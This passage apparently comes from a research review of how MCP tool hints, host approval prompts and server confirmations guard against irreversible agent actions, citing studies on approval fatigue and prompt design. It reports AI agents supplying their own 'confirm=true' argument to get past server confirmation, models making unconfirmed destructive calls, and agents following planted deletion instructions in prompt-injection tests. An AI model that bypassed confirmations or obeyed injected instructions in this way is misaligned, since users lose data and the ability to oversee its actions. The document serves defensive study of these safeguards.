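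The best figures on change come from Bharti's study, cited by Afsar, which compared 120 snapshots of the official registry taken over 89 days. Within 30 days, 11.9% of entries had changed and 3.3% had a new description. Three-quarters of entries never changed, and the 5% of servers that changed most accounted for 61% of the changes.

Rechecking the servers that had changed most in the past missed most of those that changed later. Bharti ranked servers by their past changes and rechecked the top 5%, which found only about 20% of the servers already in the registry whose descriptions later changed. It found about 10% of all such servers, because roughly half had joined the registry after the ranking. New servers also change the most. In a group that Bharti followed throughout, the rate fell from 20.2 changes per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 6.9 in the tenth, so a server approved in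 its first week should be rechecked early.

Bharti recommends storing a hash (a short fingerprint) of the exact text an auditor judged, and rechecking as soon as the hash changes. For a registry of about 19,000 servers, this meant around 39 rechecks a day. A full monthly sweep to catch anything this misses would add about 630 a day. Bharti's own scanner shows why the hash is needed. Of its 18,543 stored verdicts, 747 applied to descriptions that were no longer published. About half of those were out of date from the start because the scanner had read an old copy of the registry.

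This evidence covers only the short descriptions in the registry. Bharti did not observe tool lists, hints or behaviour, and found no earlier study that had measured how fast live tools change. The 3.3% figure can't be used to estimate how often hints become wrong, because an author can change a tool without updating its registry entry.

OpenAI periodically fetches each listed server's tool definitions, including the hints, and compares them with the published ones. It removes deleted tools immediately and holds new and changed definitions until they pass automated checks. But calls go to the developer's live server, so new code takes effect before any scan can find it.

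Under this arrangement, a hint can be wrong even when the developer is honest. Suppose a developer changes search_mail so that it marks the messages it finds as read, and changes readOnlyHint to false. Until the new definition passes, users have the new behaviour with the old hint, which still labels the tool read-only. OpenAI tells developers to keep their servers compatible with the old definition in the meantime, which avoids the problem if they comply.

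Anthropic lets developers change a listed server's tools without submitting the server again. With plugins, whose files it can hold, it scans each new version and keeps serving the old one until the new one passes. A directory can't do that for a remote server, because it has no copy of the old code to run.

### What a host should do when a hint changes

A host can apply Bharti's method to tools by storing a hash of a tool's whole definition (name, description, arguments and hints) when a user or administrator approves it, and comparing that hash with a new one each time the server sends its tool list. How the host should respond to a change depends on its direction.

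If a hint becomes more cautious, the host should apply it immediately, whoever wrote it. The host should also tell the user, because either the tool has changed or the old hint was wrong. If the old hint was wrong, calls that ran without a prompt may have made changes, and someone should check the log while there is still time to undo them.

If a hint changes to suggest less risk, the host should keep the old value until a trusted reviewer has checked the new one. Most such changes are probably honest, but waiting adds only a few more prompts.

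Sometimes a tool's hints stay the same while the rest of its definition changes. A delete_file tool that used to move files to the trash might gain an argument called "permanent". It is still marked destructive, so a host that compares only hints would miss the change, and a user's standing approval for the tool would now cover permanent deletion. The host should cancel that approval and ask again.

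The hardest case is a change in behaviour that leaves the definition untouched, as with the wallpaper tool, because a hash of the definition can't reveal it. If the server runs on the user's own computer, the host can lock the program and its components to exact versions and treat any update as a new tool, but this doesn't cover online services that the program calls. For a remote server, the host can only let approvals expire after a set period and limit what the server's credentials allow in the meantime. The first period should be short, given how much new servers change.

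## Whether acting on hints stops irreversible calls, and at what cost

A hint can stop a call only if software acts on it. Even if an author correctly marks a tool as destructive, the host may ignore the mark or show a prompt that the user approves without reading. Researchers have measured both problems, though usually in separate studies.

### Servers that leave the question to the host

Yao and colleagues examined what servers do before a destructive call. They started from 17,554 public repositories in the official MCP registry, took the 200 with the most GitHub stars, and drew 800 of the rest at random. A program searched the code for tools and flagged 1,995 as possibly destructive, based on clues such as their names, descriptions and hints. Two AI models then read the code behind 366 of these, with a third settling disagreements, and found 269 to be destructive.

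They use "destructive" to mean that some call can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send a message, move money or run arbitrary commands. This definition is much closer to "irreversible" than the protocol's, and it covers send_mail, which the protocol treats as additive.

| What the server does before a destructive call | Estimated share of destructive tools |
|---|---|
| Nothing, and the tool has no destructive hint | 70% |
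| Nothing, but the tool is marked destructive | 20% |
| Requires a confirmation that the model can supply itself | 8.9% |
| Asks the user, but goes ahead if the host can't relay the question | 0.2% |
| Refuses unless a person has agreed | 0.5% |

The first two rows mean that about 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation on the server's side (the 95% interval is 82% to 95%). The split between those two rows is much less certain, because the program failed to flag 83% of the destructive tools in the 40 repositories where Yao and colleagues listed every tool. They had to correct for these misses.

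The third row offers little protection. A typical tool of this kind refuses to delete anything until the call includes an argument such as "confirm=true", but the model writes that argument itself. In a live test, five hosts were asked to delete a note through such a tool, and in all five the model supplied the confirmation with no person involved.

Elicitation, where the server prompts the user, should work better, but many servers don't require an answer. In the sampled repositories, 168 tools prompt the user by default before doing something destructive. If the host can't relay the prompt, 30 of them run without confirmation, 100 accept confirmation from the model, and only 38 refuse to run. For instance, one database server's tool for deleting an entire database runs without prompting the user on any host that lacks elicitation.

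The developers of a server for the mapping program QGIS turned off its confirmation by default because, they wrote, hosts "gate destructive tool calls themselves".

### What hosts do by default

That expectation is usually wrong, because 32 of the 41 open-source hosts that Yao and colleagues traced have no approval step in a default setup. These are 16 of the 25 applications and all 16 developer toolkits. Of the other nine hosts, seven prompt before ordinary MCP calls, Qwen Code uses an AI classifier to decide, and Codex CLI follows the hint-based rule described earlier.

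Marking a tool as destructive had no effect in the 39 hosts other than Codex and Qwen Code. Some of these hosts prompt for approval whether or not the tool is marked, and the rest never prompt. This is partly excusable for the toolkits, since 12 of the 16 let developers decide whether to add an approval step.

A larger but less detailed study found much the same. In *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) had a language model classify the code of 1,723 GitHub applications, after testing the method on 50 they had labelled by hand. They found that 37.2% had a step that holds a tool call until the user approves it. In the smaller study, eight of the 25 applications (32%) have a rule that does this by default. The larger study counted any application with an approval step in its code, so it could include some where the step is off until a user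 turns it on.

Majeed and colleagues found that 77.2% of applications let users choose in advance which servers or tools the agent may use. Like a hint, a list of allowed servers or tools covers every call to a tool. One application in five had neither a list nor an approval step. Logging was more common, at 90.8%. A log can help someone find out what needs undoing, but only after the call has run.

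### What different defaults would change

Whether anyone sees a destructive call depends on both the server and the host, so Yao and colleagues paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each host and worked out what would happen under default settings. They then repeated the calculation with three changes. The table gives the results for the 25 applications.

| Defaults | Destructive tools that run unapproved | Destructive tools that the server refuses to run | Harmless tools that trigger a prompt |
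|---|---|---|---|
| As they are now | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host relays the server's questions | 56.7% | 0% | 35.2% |
| Every host prompts unless a tool is declared safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every server refuses unless a person answers | 0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

The last column covers only tools that the program flagged and the models then judged not destructive. "Declared safe" means marked read-only or non-destructive.

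The 60.7% figure depends on which hosts are in the sample. Including the toolkits raises it to 74.9%, and adding seven closed-source applications to the original 25 lowers it to 47.5%. It also weights every pair of tool and application equally, however rarely people use them together, so it isn't the share of destructive calls that run without approval. The missing approval step matters most when someone is trying to misuse the agent. In the same study, several inexpensive models followed deletion instructions that an attacker had planted in content they read.

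Relaying every server's questions would help little, because few servers ask any. Making every server refuse would stop all unapproved calls but also block a lot of useful work, much as POLAR's refusals lowered the success of the strongest models. Some of those refusals would be unnecessary, because a server can't detect whether the host has already asked the user. Yao and colleagues suggest letting hosts declare that they obtain a person's approval, so that servers would refuse only when nobody had been asked.

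Prompting unless a tool is declared safe, as the protocol's cautious defaults imply, lets far fewer destructive tools run without approval. However, most of the improvement comes from prompting for tools that have no hint. A host that prompted before every call would let no destructive tool run without approval. Compared with that host, one that skips the prompt when a tool is declared safe spares its user 17% of the prompts for harmless tools in this group, but lets 5.4% of the destructive tools run without approval.

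For tools like these, trusting the hints does more harm than good. We again assume that asking about an irreversible call prevents, on average, a loss equivalent to ten prompts. If an agent makes 100 calls to the harmless tools and 100 to the destructive ones, trusting the hints saves about 23 prompts (17 for harmless calls and 5 or 6 for destructive ones) but causes a loss equivalent to 54 prompts.

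The trade-off looks better across all tools than among the flagged ones, which were those that already seemed dangerous. In the census by Trofimov and Novikov, between 63% and 71% of tools were declared read-only or non-destructive, so acting on hints would spare users most prompts. Most of the spared prompts would presumably be for tools such as search_mail, whose names already suggest that they only read.

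Relying on hints is most harmful with destructive tools that don't look destructive. When Yao and colleagues added the tools their program had failed to flag, the share running without approval under this rule rose from 5.4% to at least 10.6% across all hosts. The second figure is a minimum because they assumed that any tool the program had missed entirely has no hints and would therefore trigger a prompt.

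Some of these hints will be correct under the protocol, such as the non-destructive mark on send_mail. A host could still prompt before such calls if it prompted for every tool that isn't read-only, but users would see more prompts.

### Whether people read the prompts

These figures count a call as approved if someone had to click a button. Yao and colleagues point out that the figures don't measure whether that person read the request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* warns that people stop paying close attention when an agent asks often, a problem it calls approval fatigue.

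*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a coding study with 1,053 hired testers. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An AI classifier that reviews each call blocked 89% of the same commands.

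Anthropic published these results to justify replacing prompts with that classifier, so it had an interest in prompts performing badly. The testers worked in a test environment, where they would have lost nothing if a file had been deleted. People protecting their own work may do better, though probably not as well as they expect.

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, but that rate alone shows little because most requests are routine. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude submits for approval, so people evidently do object when they have something substantial to judge.

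In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people who don't work in software supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions. Twelve of the 34 approved the unrequested permanent deletion of an old timesheet. Some of the other approvals may have been deliberate, since a user might welcome an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight.

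A second group first wrote standing rules, such as "never delete anything". This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group blocked about 20 percentage points less of the unrequested activity than the first group. Most members had set their rules to "ask" and then approved what the agent asked for. In a third group, an AI model approved routine actions, which left an average of ten prompts for people to review. This group also blocked slightly less than the group that saw all 18. Fewer prompts didn't lead to more careful reading, though the session may have been too short to tire anyone.

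In the earlier rule for when to ask, p × m × q × L > c, q is the chance that the person notices an unwanted call. With the earlier values for the other terms, a host should ask only if p, the chance that the call is irreversible, is above 1/(20q). Halving q doubles that threshold.

| Source of the estimate | Unwanted calls that people catch | Ask only if the chance of irreversibility is above |
|---|---|---|
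| Yan, every action needs approval | 59.6% | 8% |
| The earlier assumption | 50% | 10% |
| Anthropic, early in a session | 17% | 29% |
| Anthropic, all testers | 13.6% | 37% |
| Anthropic, after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 100% |

In the earlier illustration, a tool marked destructive had a one-in-three chance of being irreversible. On these figures, asking the user before running that tool is worthwhile at the start of a session but not after an hour of clicking through prompts. The calls are no safer by then, but the prompt is no longer a useful protection, so the host needs a different one, such as a classifier, a saved copy or an outright block.

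Unnecessary prompts could tire people enough to cancel the benefit of better defaults. At present, a person is asked in about 35% of the pairings between destructive tools and applications. Prompting unless a tool is declared safe would raise this to about 94%. If people catch 17% of the unwanted calls they are asked about in both cases, the share of all unwanted calls they stop rises from 6% to 16%. But if the extra prompts tire them so much that they catch only 5%, the share falls to just under 5%, slightly worse than today. This comparison is pessimistic because it assumes the freshest users under today's defaults and the most tired users under the new one.

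### What the prompt contains

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, varied the content of prompts instead of their number. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. In one example, the user has said an auditor should receive only summary totals, and the agent asks to send the auditor a file. The request looks fine, but the agent had earlier copied the raw invoices into that file.

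| What the prompt contained | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

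The drop from the first row to the last is large, though the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Most of the drop came from giving people more facts. No hint could have supplied those facts, because a hint on the sending tool can't describe where a particular file came from.

The fuller prompt takes twice as long to read, so it isn't always worth showing. If a prompt's burden is proportional to the time it takes, and the other assumptions stay the same, the short version is worth showing once the chance that a call is irreversible passes 11%, and the full version becomes the better choice at about 17%. These thresholds ignore the small rise in refusals of legitimate requests. They are so close that a host might as well show the full version whenever it prompts the user.

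A hint might still help by directing people's attention. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners, 76.6% of whom said they check requests to write, delete or gain privileges more carefully than others. A clear "destructive" label could trigger that extra care if it appeared on few enough prompts to stand out, though nobody seems to have tested this.

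People probably overstate their own care, yet only about 48% of those practitioners believed they read requests carefully, while a third skimmed them and a fifth approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64% often approve at least one type of action without close review. Reviewing code carefully made little difference, since the figure was still 61% among developers who did so. Those who inspected the exact changes to the code were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review, perhaps because they had something concrete to check.

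Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. Of these, 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved an uninformative prompt. Among the reports that made clear whether the damage could be repaired, 40% described at least some permanent loss. The true share is probably lower, because people are more likely to report a disaster than a near miss, but some users have clearly lost files by approving actions without thought.

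### A replay of recorded runs

A host could reduce unnecessary prompts by considering what has already happened in a session. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on 2,158 recorded runs from two benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ²-bench. They counted the recorded calls where each rule would have triggered a prompt, without rerunning any agent.

Of these runs, 1,209 were benign and the rest contained planted instructions. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and Waghmare and Sufi could identify the call responsible in 29 of them.

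| Rule | Harmful calls that trigger a prompt, of 29 | Prompts in the benign runs | Successful benign runs with no prompt, of 770 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask only about high-severity calls | 9 | 1,087 | 312 |
| Ask before every write | 18 | 1,895 | 118 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 | 119 |
| Session guard that treats web reads as harmless | 18 | 1,891 | 119 |

A host would follow the second rule if it skipped the prompt only for read-only tools and every hint were correct. Even with perfect hints, then, that host would have missed 11 of the 29 harmful calls. The session guard described earlier, which prompts before data can leave a session, caught all 29 with only nine more benign prompts, an increase of about 0.5%.

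The whole improvement depends on treating a web read as a possible disclosure. Without that assumption, the guard catches the same number as the simpler rule. The earlier example of the stolen bank statement shows that this assumption is sound. The last two rows differ by only 13 benign prompts, so these runs must have included few web reads that would trigger a prompt. However, an agent doing research online after reading the user's files would cause many more prompts, unless its operator approved a long list of sites in advance.

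Both the guard and the write rule would interrupt users often. Under either, about 85% of the successful benign runs would have included at least one prompt, and benign runs would have averaged about 1.6 prompts each. A user who gave an agent 32 benign tasks in a row would see about 50 prompts, and by that many prompts Anthropic's testers were catching only one dangerous command in 20.

The replay is also limited to runs from one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and newer agents may behave differently. A refusal would have changed what the agent did next, which a recording can't show. A confirmation prompt before a harmful call stops it only if the user says no.

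### Whether models use the declarations themselves

A model that knew a tool was destructive could ask the user before calling it, instead of relying on the host. Kovalenko and Redchych tested this in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (2026), using EffectWorld, a simulated environment in which every tool declares its effect. A "destructive" tool there makes a change that can't be undone, because it deletes data, reaches other people or moves money. The declarations are correct, so this is close to the best case for them.

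Qwen3-4B, a small open model, was trained on office tasks such as scheduling meetings and sending email, then given 547 tasks in an online shop whose tools it had never seen. In both settings, it was instructed to get confirmation before any irreversible action.

| Version of the model | Unconfirmed destructive calls in the shop | Shop tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 7 | 74.4% |
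| Trained on office tasks | 24 | 82.6% |
| The same, with effects shown in the tool descriptions | 19 | 83.9% |
| Trained on office tasks, plus examples of declining when no tool fits | 64 | 73.9% |
| Trained on office tasks, then trained to prefer correct actions over specific mistakes | 5 | 67.1% |

When the effects were shown, unconfirmed destructive calls fell from 24 to 19, a difference that could be due to chance. The model with no extra training made seven such calls. The share of purchases made after a confirmation rose from 32% to 50%, but half still went through without one.

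In the office, the original model made 94 unconfirmed destructive calls in 498 tasks, and the first trained version made none. The trained version had apparently learned to ask before using particular tools without learning the general rule those tools illustrated. Kovalenko and Redchych tried to prevent this in the third version by renaming the tools in a third of the office examples, but that evidently wasn't enough.

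Other training changes had much larger effects than the declarations. Teaching the model to decline unsuitable requests, which has little to do with confirmation, raised the count to 64. The model with the lowest count, five, also completed the fewest tasks.

Three other small models showed a similar pattern, with one or two unconfirmed calls each before training and 45, 6 and 39 afterwards. One of them, Phi-4-mini, rarely managed to call any tool before training, so its low count then means little. All four models are far weaker than today's leading ones, which may make better use of a declaration.

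Often the model never receives the declaration. The first versions that Kovalenko and Redchych trained received only each tool's name, description and arguments, so the two had to write the effects into the descriptions. To inform the model that emptying the trash is permanent, a server's author should likewise say so in the description of empty_trash, as well as setting the hint.
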